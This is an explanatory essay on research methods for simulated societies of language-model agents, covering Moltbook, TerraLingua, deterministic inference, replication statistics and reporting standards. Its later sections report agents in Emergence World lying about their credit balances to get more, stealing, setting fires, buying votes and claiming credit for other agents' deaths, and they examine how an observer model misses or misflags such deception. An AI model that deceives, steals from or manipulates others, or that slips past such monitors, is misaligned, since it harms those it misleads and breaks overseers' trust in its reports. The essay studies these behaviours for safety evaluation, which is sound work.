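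People may have produced much of the activity on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news outlet 404 Media found that people could use the site's exposed database to post as any agent.

Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to separate human from agent activity by timing. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, to read the forum and perhaps post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore calculated how much the gaps between an account's posts varied:

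CoV = *σ* / *μ*

CoV is the coefficient of variation, *μ* is the average gap and *σ* is the standard deviation of the gaps. Gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give a CoV of about 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.44.

Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. The data covered 55,932 agents, so the method left out more than four-fifths of them.

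Regular posting around the clock is good evidence of automation, but irregular posting is much weaker evidence of a person. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of three early Moltbook agents, lists several other causes of irregular posting. An agent may reply when another mentions it, retry after reaching a posting limit, or stop because its owner's laptop has shut down. It may also wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, the CoV of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − *p*). For an agent that posts half the time, this is 0.71, which Li's method would classify as unclear.

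An interruption has a bigger effect. Suppose an agent posts every four hours for two weeks, except for one 48-hour gap while its owner's laptop is off. Its CoV is about 1.1, so it would count as human-influenced under Li's threshold even if nobody had prompted it.

*Form Without Function* (2026) found this sort of irregularity in accounts that were almost certainly automated. Of the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of its data, 99 had irregular gaps, although the median gap was under four minutes. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures include comments, so they aren't directly comparable with Li's, which cover only posts. They show that a program's activity can be very irregular.

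Li's main check on the method was a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which the site reset every agent's login. But the paper describes the restart in two conflicting ways. In the first, human-influenced accounts came back first because owners had to log their agents in again, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. In the second, autonomous agents came back before the human operators because they needed no manual reconfiguration. The figures could both be right, since the second description covers a longer period, but the explanations contradict each other.

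Li also traces six kinds of viral content to the accounts that posted them first, and reports that none of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Two of them couldn't be classified by timing. If the other four had been drawn at random from the classified accounts, the chance that none would be autonomous is (1 − 0.153)⁴, or about 51%. Li also treats a drop in such posts after the shutdown as a sign that people had been behind them. But a drop can't by itself identify who started a trend, since posts in which agents wrote about "my human" also fell almost fourfold, and Li attributes those to the site's own suggestions to agents.

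Even a perfect test of whether an account is automated wouldn't show that the agent acts independently of its owner. An owner can write a personality file that tells an agent to found a religion, and the agent can then preach on a regular schedule. Four accounts produced 131,399 comments, nearly a third of those in Li's initial data. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which Li takes as a sign of central coordination.

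*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more cautious. It does not assume that every Moltbook account is non-human, and it limits its conclusions to text that looks as if an agent wrote it. The public record probably can't support stronger conclusions, because the site never reliably recorded who wrote what.

### TerraLingua opens to the public

Cognizant AI Lab opened the public version of TerraLingua on 22 July 2026 and presents it as a solution to Moltbook's problem. Anyone with an API key, a code that gives a program access to a commercial model, can add an agent. The lab says that no human can enter the world as an agent and that the system logs every interaction.

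If this is right, a visitor can't type an agent's next move, which is a clear improvement on Moltbook. But visitors still have a lot of influence. According to the lab's page for *TerraLingua*, visitors choose an agent's name, personality, underlying model and motivational prompt. In the closed experiments, one paragraph of the prompt strongly affected how much agents wrote. Visitors can also add their own artifacts to the world for agents to read and pass on.

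One run from the earlier experiments shows how much a single artifact might matter. At step 0, an artifact contained a warning about unknown dangers and advice to proceed with care. By step 9, there was a warning not to approach food, and by step 35 there was another that all food areas were fatal. The agents gave one another energy for more warnings. They collected less and less food, and the population starved although food was abundant and safe.

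If a false warning spreads among agents in the closed world, it looks like a belief they built up among themselves. In the public world, a visitor could have written the first warning as a joke, and an observer who saw only the later artifacts would still attribute the belief to the agents. Since later artifacts build on earlier ones, a visitor's note could influence the agents' culture long after the visitor had left.

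Outside input of this kind doesn't breach containment if researchers record it. The log would need to preserve the full text of every visitor's prompt and mark which artifacts came from people. Researchers could then exclude every lineage of artifacts that descends from human input. They could also copy the world, keep one copy closed, open the other to visitors, and compare several such pairs. Without a comparison like this, it is hard to say what the agents would have done on their own, although the lab calls the public world a controlled environment.

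### Conditions for a safe run

A safe run needs at least the following:

- Least access: agents have only the connections that the research question requires. A study of how agents share food doesn't need the internet, and a study of how they react to news can use recorded articles.
- Simulated substitutes for outside services: if agents need email, a bank or a shop, the researchers build an imitation inside the world. The real passwords and payment details stay outside.
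- A stopping rule: before the run, the researchers write down which events will end it, such as any unexplained outgoing connection. The software cuts the connection automatically, because agents may act much faster than a person can respond. A simulated theft needn't stop the run, but an attempt to reach a real account should.
- A named person responsible: one person has the authority to stop the run without asking anyone else, and a deputy takes over when that person is asleep or away. Ideally, neither of them depends on the run for a publication or a product launch.

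## Repeating a run and repeating a finding

Even a contained and fully logged simulation shows only one way events could unfold. If ten agents share a town for two weeks and start stealing, a reader will want to know whether they would steal again if the simulation were rerun.

### Three kinds of repetition

An *exact replay* reproduces a run action for action. It helps a researcher explain that run, for example by pausing just before an agent steals something to see what information it had. It can't show that the run was typical, because it provides no new runs for comparison.

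A *statistical replication* uses new runs and reproduces the distribution of outcomes. If four of ten simulated towns collapse in one laboratory and five of ten in another, the second has replicated the finding, even though no two towns had the same history. Such a replication supports claims about how often something happens with a given model, prompt and set of rules.

Replicating a study with another model or world changes something the original kept fixed. General claims, such as the claim that scarcity makes AI agents cooperate, need this kind of replication. The 40 runs in *TerraLingua* all used one model, so by themselves they support claims only about that model on that grid. If a finding fails to replicate with a new model, the result can be hard to interpret, because the model may lack the social tendency or may be worse at finding food.

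Most claims about societies don't depend on replaying a run exactly. Psychologists replicate findings even though they can't replay a participant. Conversely, a simulation may replay perfectly from one *seed*, the number a program uses to generate its random choices, and turn out quite differently with another.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What changes between runs | What a researcher can do |
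|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model draws each word from a probability distribution | Fix the seed, if the server accepts one |
| Numerical differences | Rounding inside the model varies with the server's workload | Run an open model in a deterministic mode |
| Order of actions | Two agents reach for the same food, and a different one gets it | Seed the order, or record it |
| Live data | The news and weather are different | Replay recorded data |
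| Silent updates | The company changes the model behind an unchanged name | Request a dated version and test it regularly |
| Retirement | The company withdraws the model | Use a model whose files anyone can keep |

TerraLingua shuffles the order of actions at every step, and a seed can reproduce the shuffle. In a world that runs continuously, the order may depend on how quickly each company's server replies, which a seed cannot control.

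### One prompt, a thousand times

Language models generate text one token at a time. A setting called *temperature* controls how random each choice of token is. At temperature 0 the model always selects the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, when giving Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

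The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores.

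Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the relevant *kernels*, the small programs that run on the chip, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the default software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, and the deterministic version took 55 seconds, or 42 after some improvement.

If a researcher runs all the agents in a simulated society on one server, their requests share batches. A long message from one agent can then slightly alter the rounding in another agent's reply, even if the second agent never receives the message. The effect has no social meaning, but it is enough to prevent an exact replay.

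Differences in batches may not explain all the variation between runs. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent one prompt at a time to a small model at temperature 0 on Nvidia's H100 chip, and repeated runs still produced different text. At the 280th token, one candidate's score had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the top two. The variation stopped when they switched off one component of the default software. Their result is an exception to Thinking Machines Lab's claim that the model's calculation gives the same result whenever the server processes exactly the same requests.

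### What has changed since 2025

Developers quickly adopted the kernels. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), published the same month, announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running open models. The average slowdown was 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test.

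SGLang's mode also works above temperature 0, because each request can carry its own seed. Researchers who simulate societies often want agents to vary, and this mode lets them run ten towns with ten seeds and still reproduce any one of them.

vLLM, another such program, now has a similar mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* recommends it for debugging and for reinforcement learning, among other uses. However, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that "deterministic" has limits. They compared the scores that a model assigned to possible next tokens when the server processed the same text in different ways, and counted a match only if every bit agreed. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched every time. With Gemma 3 4B, all four deterministic set-ups they tried from vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons in every category. In one category, two of the four matched only 5 times out of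 384.

One of their tests compared reused calculations with fresh ones. To save work, a server may keep its calculations for a piece of text and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. This would be routine in a simulated society, where agents often share a long opening passage about the rules. On Gemma, the reused and fresh calculations matched in only 9 to 13 of 14 comparisons under the deterministic modes. Qin and colleagues built their own engine, which passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and comes with a formal proof covering its scheduling and kernels. Many of the mismatches in the other engines would not change the chosen token, since a difference in the last bit matters only when two candidates are nearly tied.

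The other queries in a batch can change what an agent does. Qi and colleagues report that two of 188 queries from a standard test of tool use produced a different function call when the rest of the batch changed. Agents in Emergence World act entirely through tool calls, so a different call there would be a different action.

Speed remains an obstacle to deterministic inference. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needs determinism forces the whole batch onto slower kernels and cuts the server's output by 56%. Faster deterministic kernels may be feasible, but they would require extensive work for each model and type of hardware, and *LLM-42* describes deterministic inference as still largely confined to debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) avoids most of the special kernels by padding batches to a fixed shape, and BlockLock protects only the requests that need determinism.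 A research team that wants to replay one simulated town can probably accept a slower server.

All these remedies require control of the server. A researcher who rents a closed model can use them only if the company offers them, and companies may offer less control than before. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of its interface rejects any request that sets a temperature, even to 0.

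### How small differences compound

Suppose each call to the model repeats exactly with probability *p*, given the same prompt, and the calls are independent. A run of *N* calls then repeats exactly with probability *p*ᴺ. With *p* = 0.9999 and *N* = 10,000,

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ *e*⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

A server that fails once in 10,000 calls would therefore spoil nearly two-thirds of 10,000-call replays. TerraLingua's core runs lasted 1,671 steps on average. If the population stayed near 20, a run of that length would take about 33,400 calls, and the chance of repeating it exactly at the same failure rate would be 3.5%. For a 95% chance of an exact repeat over 10,000 calls, the server could fail only about once in 195,000 calls.

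The independence assumption is a simplification, because mismatches concentrate on prompts where two tokens are almost tied. But the exact number hardly matters, since a single mismatch is enough to make two runs diverge. For example, an agent's note might read "being12 took energy" in one run and "being12 stole from me" in the other. The note becomes part of the agent's next prompt, so the next call has different input in each run. If the agent then walks north instead of east, a neighbour may get the food the agent would have eaten, and the difference can spread to the whole population.

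Two runs can differ in every detail and still be alike in the ways that matter. Similarly, a small error ruins a weather forecast three weeks ahead but not an estimate of the average temperature in July. But some TerraLingua runs with the same settings ended very differently, so researchers need to measure how similar runs are rather than assume it.

### Replaying a recording

A researcher can avoid the problem by recording the model's replies. The software computes each new state of the world from the old state *s*, the agents' actions and its own random choices *r*, such as the order of moves:

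*s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *r*ₜ).

If the log contains the starting state, every action and every random choice, the software can recompute the whole history without calling a model. This costs almost nothing and works even after the company withdraws the model. A critic could then recount a town's crimes using a different definition of crime, or check what an agent could see when it set a building on fire.

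The method stops working as soon as anyone changes something in the run. For example, a researcher might delete the "command beacon" in TerraLingua, an artifact that ordered all beings to report to one spot, and replay the run to find out whether it caused the later calls for autonomy. But agents that had read the beacon would now have different prompts, and the recording has no replies to them. If the software used the old replies anyway, the agents would still protest against the order even though it had been deleted.

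So from the point of the change onwards, the researcher has to call the model again. One new continuation without the beacon would be weak evidence, because a new continuation with the beacon would also differ from the recording. A fair test would compare perhaps ten continuations with the beacon and ten without it. If calls for autonomy appeared in eight of those with the beacon and two of those without it, the beacon probably mattered.

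To reduce the number of model calls, the software can keep using the recording for every agent whose prompt is unchanged and call the model only for the others. TerraLingua's agents see only a short distance, so those on the far side of the grid could follow the recording for many steps before the change reached them. This approach still requires access to the original model.

### When the model changes or disappears

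xAI no longer offers Grok 4.1 Fast, which drove one of the five towns in Emergence World. According to the company's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for the old model now go to Grok 4.3 instead of failing. Anyone who reruns the Grok town with the original code will therefore get Grok 4.3 agents labelled "Grok 4.1 Fast", and may conclude that the original result was a fluke.

The study by Akkil and colleagues is dated the same month that the retirement took effect. The software developer Simon Willison noted that xAI gave customers two weeks' notice, which is less time than one of the towns took to run. The mixed town had three Grok agents, so nobody can repeat that run through xAI either.

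Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to a retired model produce an error, which is much safer for research. It does not plan to retire Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the Claude town, before 17 February 2027. But it retired Claude 3.5 Haiku in February 2026, so researchers can no longer use Anthropic's own platforms to check Masumori and Ikegami's finding that this model usually gave energy to a starving neighbour. The company acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the models' weights, the numbers that define them, and hopes to make old models available again.

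Akkil and colleagues promise to name the closest available successor when a model disappears. This helps, but a run with the successor is a replication with a different model. If the result differs, the original finding may still be correct for the original model.

Updates without notice are harder to catch. If a company changes a model on the eighth day of a 15-day run and the agents' behaviour shifts, the researchers may well describe the shift as drift. To guard against this, they can send the model a fixed set of test prompts every day and compare how often it gives each answer from day to day. Comparing single replies won't work, since those vary even when the model hasn't changed.

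### The run is the unit of evidence

Agents in the same simulated town share a history, so neither the agents nor their actions are independent observations. If one agent in a town of ten burns down the library, research stops for all ten. A run can contain thousands of actions, but counting each agent or action as a separate observation is a mistake that ecologists call *pseudoreplication*.

Suppose each agent's outcome has variance *σ*², and the outcomes of any two agents in the same run have correlation *ρ*. The average over *n* agents then has variance

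(*σ*²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

An average over *m* independent agents would have variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. Adding agents to the same town barely raises it. A town of 50 would count as 1.96 independent agents, and no town of any size would reach 2. The same 50 agents in five separate towns of ten would count as about 9.1.

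A researcher can't estimate *ρ* from a single run. If all ten agents become thieves, they may have learned from one another, or the model may tend towards theft in every town. The researcher can only distinguish these explanations with more runs, because agents that interact don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

This choice greatly changes the strength of the evidence from the Claude and Grok towns. All ten Claude agents survived and all ten Grok agents died. If the model made no difference and the agents lived or died independently, the chance that all ten survivors would be Claude's is 1 in 184,756. If each town instead survived or collapsed as a whole, there are only two observations, and the chance that the surviving town would be Claude's is 1 in 2.

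The same applies to actions. Although the run contained thousands of them, the Claude agents' three violations in the mixed town were all part of one quarrel, and a second run might have had no quarrels or several.

Some of the broader conclusions in Emergence World also rest on a few towns. Akkil and colleagues report that the towns had clearly diverged within the first week, and suggest that early data could predict how a society will end up. But with only one published run per condition, each ending goes with a different mix of models, so the first week's data might predict the ending only because it reveals which models are running. A better test would run several towns with the same model and compare the first weeks of those that later failed with the first weeks of those that did not. Akkil and colleagues also report that outcomes fall into a few distinct types rather than along a continuum.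 Five outcomes are too few to show this, because even points drawn from a continuum usually leave gaps.

### Events that never happened

Safety claims are often about things that did not occur, such as a town without crime. Let *p* be the probability that an event happens at least once in a run. As with breaches of containment, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with never having seen it, set this chance to 5%:

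(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs without the event | Highest compatible probability per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*. It is a worst case rather than an estimate, but the worst case is usually what matters for safety.

The published Claude town had no crimes in 15 days. By this bound, crimes could still occur in as many as 95% of such towns. TerraLingua ran each condition five times, which lowers the bound, but an event absent from all five runs could still occur in nearly half of further runs.

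Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times. They report that the overall character of each town was the same every time, although the numbers varied, and they present one representative run for each. This consistency makes chance a much less likely explanation for the biggest contrasts. Suppose three Claude towns all survived and three Grok towns all collapsed. If the model made no difference, the chance that the three collapsed towns would all be Grok towns is 1 in 20. With five of each, it is 1 in 252.

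But a reader can't put "several" into a formula. It is also unclear whether every Claude town was free of crime, since a repeat with two thefts might still count as having the same character. The released logs cover only the representative runs, so outsiders can't check. A table listing survivors, crimes and new laws for each run would resolve both points in less than a page.

Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about how the models rank, but a headline naming the safest model would need such a claim.

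### What a report should contain

Researchers who build agent-based models with fixed rules already have a standard for describing them. The ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues published the ODD protocol, short for Overview, Design concepts and Details, in 2006 and have revised it twice. It has seven parts:

- the purpose of the model, and the patterns by which to judge it
- the entities, their variables and the scales of space and time
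- the processes, and the order in which they happen
- the design concepts, such as what agents sense, how they interact and where chance enters
- the starting state
- any input data from outside
- the submodels, meaning the full details of each process

The part on ordering would have specified when Sugarscape's agents burn their sugar, which later programmers had to decide for themselves. The part on input data would cover Emergence World's weather and news.

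ODD is meant to let other researchers rebuild a model from its description. With language-model agents, this fails at ODD's last part, the description of submodels. The most important submodel is a language model with billions of parameters, which researchers can only identify by name in a report. If the company withdraws the language model, its name is no longer enough to rebuild the simulation. A report on a simulated society therefore needs some items beyond those in ODD.

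| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and dates of each run | The same name may later refer to a different model |
| Every prompt in full, including those for referees and observer models | In TerraLingua, one paragraph more than doubled the number of artifacts per agent |
| Temperature, memory length, token limits and other settings | A setting that the provider has fixed belongs here too |
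| Seeds, the rule for ordering actions, and the server's software and hardware | An exact replay needs all of them |
| Number of runs planned, finished and discarded, with reasons | Readers can't otherwise tell a typical run from a selected one |
| Results for each run | An average can conceal two opposite outcomes |
| The rule for choosing any run described in detail | "Representative" can mean typical, or merely interesting |

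An accurate report can still mislead readers if it leaves out some runs. Suppose a pattern appears in 20% of runs and a team runs the simulation ten times. The chance that at least one run shows the pattern is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the team described only that run, a fairly rare event would look normal.

Teams also have good reasons to discard runs, such as a server failure. But longer runs are more likely to hit a fault, so discarding faulty runs will make societies look shorter-lived than they are. It is safer to decide in advance which faults disqualify a run, and to report how long each disqualified run lasted. A run that ends because its agents have died should still be counted, because their deaths are a result of the simulation.

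Nakamura and colleagues argue that results are easier to reproduce when researchers can configure every component of a framework. They are probably right, but this configurability also gives researchers more settings to try before they find one that works, so they should also report the settings that didn't.

### Open models and closed ones

Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model. A researcher can keep a copy indefinitely, run it in a deterministic mode and give it to a critic. TerraLingua uses an open-weight model, and TerraLingua's code and data are also public, so another laboratory can add 20 more runs to each condition at any time.

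Keeping the files doesn't guarantee an exact replay. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the same calculation may give a different result on another chip or with another version of the software, so a full archive would have to include the original chip and software. A working H100 may be hard to find in ten years. A statistical replication doesn't have this problem, because the resulting changes in rounding shouldn't noticeably shift the distribution of outcomes.

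The argument for studying closed models is that many of the agents people use run on them. Results from a 32-billion-parameter open model may not apply well to the agent that a bank deploys next year, which will probably be more capable and have different training. To answer a question about a particular product, such as whether Claude agents keep to the rules when their neighbours don't, researchers have to test that product. But the answer will go out of date, and researchers should repeat the runs while the model is still available.

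The choice also depends on money. Most teams could not afford 59 runs of 15 days, even with the cheaper models used in Emergence World. They could instead run a small open model many times to learn how much outcomes vary and which conditions matter, then use a closed model for a few runs of the most important comparison. If the two models' results agree, later researchers can keep testing the finding on the open model after the closed one is no longer available. If they disagree, the effect depends on the model, and 59 runs of the open model can't provide a safety bound for the closed one.

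## Records, observers and audits

A researcher who can't afford to repeat a 15-day run can still check someone else's, if the records are good enough. Transparency here means three different things:

- A *complete record* contains everything that happened in a run, including the text that each agent received before it acted.
- An *explanation* tells a reader why an agent acted, well enough to predict what it would have done in a slightly different situation.
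- *Outside checking* is possible when researchers have released enough for a stranger to recompute their conclusions and perhaps reject them.

In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues log every action, line of dialogue, memory, vote, proposal and tool call in a database. The log also contains the agents' diaries, which are easy to mistake for explanations of why the agents acted as they did.

### Why a diary is not an explanation

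The agent Mira voted for its own removal from the mixed town and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The log records both the vote and the diary entry, but it is not proof that the entry describes what caused the vote. A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any action, including one it took for a different reason or by chance.

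The prompt also limits what an honest diary could contain, because it instructs agents not to mention their tools, inner workings or personality in their speech or thoughts. An agent that punched a neighbour because its personality description inclined it towards confrontation would have to give another reason.

Another of Mira's statements has the same problem. According to Huxiu's *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭* (2026), three agents ran out of energy on the fourth day after a change in economic policy, and Mira called their deaths a successful purge. Mira may have planned the deaths or only claimed credit for them afterwards. A message setting out the plan before the policy changed would be much better evidence of intent than Mira's later statement.

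Some models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can save that text too if the company provides it, but it may leave out what mattered. The Grok town ran on a version of the model labelled "non-reasoning", so there was probably no such text to save.

With a complete record, researchers can test an explanation. Kade, the Claude agent that stole from Flora, had complained that Flora burned down its home. A researcher could take the prompt that Kade received just before the first theft, make a copy without any mention of the fires, and call the model 50 times with each version. If Kade stole in 20 of the 50 calls with the original prompt and one of the 50 with the edited prompt, the fires were a cause of the theft, whatever Kade wrote about it.

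### Agents that follow a formula

No such test is necessary in the digital terrarium of Kremer-Herman and colleagues, because the reason for a move is the ethical calculation that selected it. A utilitarian agent adds up the good and bad effects of each possible move on everyone affected, including itself. An altruist agent is purely selfless, and an egoist agent is purely selfish.

A simplified version shows how one can trace a choice. Let *w* be an agent's selfishness, from 0 to 1, and let it score each move as

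*w* × (its own gain) + (1 − *w*) × (the others' gain).

Suppose a rich cell would give the agent 6 units of sugar but cost its neighbours 8 in total, while a poorer cell would give it 3 and cost them nothing. With *w* = 0.5, the utilitarian weighting, the rich cell scores −1 and the poorer one 1.5, so the agent takes the poorer one. With *w* = 0.8, the scores are 3.2 and 2.4, so it takes the rich one. The choice switches at *w* = 8/11, or about 0.73, so anyone who objects to the move can dispute the value of *w*.

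Utilitarian societies were more than twice as likely to survive as the other two kinds, and gathered three times the resources. Societies whose agents were more than 80% selfish were unstable and often died out, but so were completely selfless ones. When Kremer-Herman and colleagues mixed egoists with utilitarians, societies began to do well once at least 40% of the agents were utilitarian. They found that threshold by running the simulation, since it isn't in the formula. So even when every individual choice is traceable, what happens to the society may not be obvious from the rules.

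Kremer-Herman and colleagues argue that developers of AI agents should have to publish the agents' decision-making algorithms and the moral views behind them. This would work for agents like theirs, but a language model has no short formula to publish. If its developer released the weights, outsiders could run the model but could not read the reasons for its decisions in the weights.

The drawback of this clarity is that the agents can only do what the formula covers. They can't lie to a neighbour, misread a law or propose a new one, and these behaviours are what make societies of language-model agents worth studying. The results also cover only three particular algorithms. Kremer-Herman and colleagues describe their versions of the theories as a layperson's, and they assume, without testing it, that much of ethical behaviour is computable.

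### The AI Anthropologist

Researchers who keep the language models need a way to read what the agents produce. *TerraLingua* uses an observer model, the AI Anthropologist, to analyse the logs after a run has ended. The analysis covers individual agents (their goals, decisions and life histories), groups (how communities form and organise), and the artifacts that agents leave behind.

Nothing the observer writes enters TerraLingua's simulated world, so the agents never see its labels and can't adapt their behaviour to them. In some other systems, a model judges what agents have done and its judgement determines what they try next, so the results partly reflect the model's own biases. Researchers could still introduce feedback in TerraLingua by reading the labels from one run and then rewording the prompt for the next.

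The researchers developed their labels and rating scales from exploratory runs, then fixed them so that they could compare later runs by the same criteria. This is sensible, but it is in tension with their argument that measures chosen in advance miss what is new in an open-ended world, because their own labels were fixed before the main runs began. A kind of behaviour that never appeared in the early runs would probably get the nearest existing label.

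A fixed protocol makes labels consistent, which doesn't make them correct. To estimate the error rate, people have to label a random sample without seeing the observer's answers. The share of matching labels is a poor measure when the behaviour is rare. If 20 of 1,000 actions are deceptive, an observer that never reports deception agrees with the human labels 98% of the time. So does one that finds 10 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10 honest actions. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, separates the two:

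*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The useless observer scores 0 and the other about 0.49. Outsiders can draw such a sample from TerraLingua's public data, which they can explore through an online dashboard.

### Checking for lies against the ledger

Akkil and colleagues looked for what they call *soft violations*, misconduct that breaks no explicit rule and needs no criminal tool. To find deception, the most common kind, they had an observer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions from the five towns, including private diaries and to-do lists, in batches of 50 and flag deliberate lies. They then checked each flag against the credit ledger, which records every transfer, theft and reward, and against the logs of votes, proposals and actions.

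| Town | Flags | Confirmed | Declared experiments | Not deception | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In most confirmed cases, an agent with credits to spare appealed for more by claiming to have none. In the Grok town, Mira did this while holding about 15 credits and never recharged. An agent could make the same claim honestly if its prompt showed an old balance, but Mira kept making it for too long for that to be the explanation. The neighbours could partly check such claims, because each agent's prompt lists the other residents with a rough indication of their credits.

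The observer's mistakes were systematic, so running more towns would not average them out. It flagged a Gemini agent's true complaint that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. It also flagged offers to pay for votes, which may be improper but aren't lies. All four of its flags against Claude agents in the mixed town were for such offers. Agents in a violent town have more real crimes to report, which gives the observer more chances to mistake an honest witness for a liar.

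Some of the observer's flags that failed the audit may still have been right, because they could not be checked. In the mixed town, 12 of the 28 flags survived and nine others could not be checked, so the share that were right could be anywhere from 43% to 75%. In the Gemini town, where five of 16 survived, it could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

Some of the sorting is debatable. Akkil and colleagues put the statement "I rewrote the ledger" in the last column. They also say that no tool can alter the ledger, in which case the statement must be false, though the agent may have meant it as a story rather than a lie. Some of the confirmed lies may be mistakes. Two seconds after a credit transfer failed, Genome announced that it had sent the credit. The log shows that the announcement was false, but not whether Genome knew that the transfer had failed.

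A separate check for misinformation has a similar weakness. Akkil and colleagues count an agent's mention of Lux, the newcomer that never arrived, as a fabrication because Lux is not in the list of characters. The town hall's record did not match that list, so the result depends on which one the auditors used.

### The town with no crimes

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. An inspector who counted only punches, thefts and fires would have ranked it safest, while one who counted only confirmed lies would have ranked it least safe. The two counts can also measure much the same harm, because a neighbour who gives away a credit in response to a false appeal loses as much as one whose credit is stolen.

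The Claude agents were not necessarily the least honest. The 29 flags come from about six episodes, because a claim sent to five neighbours counts five times. Almost all of the Claude town's total were false claims about credits, which are the easiest lies to check. If every flag that couldn't be checked were a lie, the mixed town would have 21 cases and overtake the Claude town. The Grok town had four confirmed cases in about four days, or about one a day, close to the Claude town's 1.2.

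In the mixed town, none of the confirmed lies came from Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues attribute 10 of the 12 to Gemini agents, but they also report three confirmed flags against Grok agents. That makes 13, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Whether to count the 11 declared experiments depends on what one wants to measure. In one, Anvil told Spark to publish a false claim on a blog or billboard so that they could study how the others reacted. The town's laws rewarded such tests. Someone studying fraud could reasonably leave them out, as Akkil and colleagues did, but a study of whether agents can rely on what they read in public should include them, because the readers were still misled.

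The deception also started late. The observer flagged nothing in the Claude town during the first nine days, so a one-week test would probably have found no crimes or lies. This is a good reason for long runs, although the observer may have missed earlier cases.

The audit covered only the flagged actions, so the number of deceptive actions the observer missed is unknown. The observer saw at most 300 characters of detail for each action, and when a call to it failed, the software counted the whole batch of 50 as innocent. In the Gemini town, it was also judging models from its own family. If a person checked a random 300 of the roughly 70,400 actions not flagged for deception and found no lies, the true rate could still be about 1%, or some 700 missed lies. Sampling only messages to other agents would be a better use of that person's time.

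Attempts and completed acts can also give opposite impressions. The Grok town had roughly 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five towns Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two bought votes and no completed bribes. In one of those two cases, the recipient returned the credits and disowned the deal. The Grok town would therefore look corrupt to someone reading its messages, even though the ledger contains almost no evidence of corruption. For a safety test, the attempts probably matter more, since a deal may have failed only because the other agent was unreliable.

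### 352 crimes or 237

Even acts as concrete as punches and fires can be hard to count. Huxiu and Gizmodo both report 352 crimes in the mixed town, the figure in the company's post, but the paper by Akkil and colleagues reports 237 explicit violations. The difference could have several causes.

| Possible reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The figures come from different runs | The company ran each configuration several times | Votes, proposals, survivors and dates match |
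| The higher figure includes threats | The project's repository lists intimidation under crime, and the paper's definition leaves it out | The lower figure already includes Kade's threat |
| The higher figure includes failed attempts | Huxiu says the Grok town's 183 crimes include dozens of attempted thefts, and the paper counts only successful ones | Huxiu's account is second-hand |
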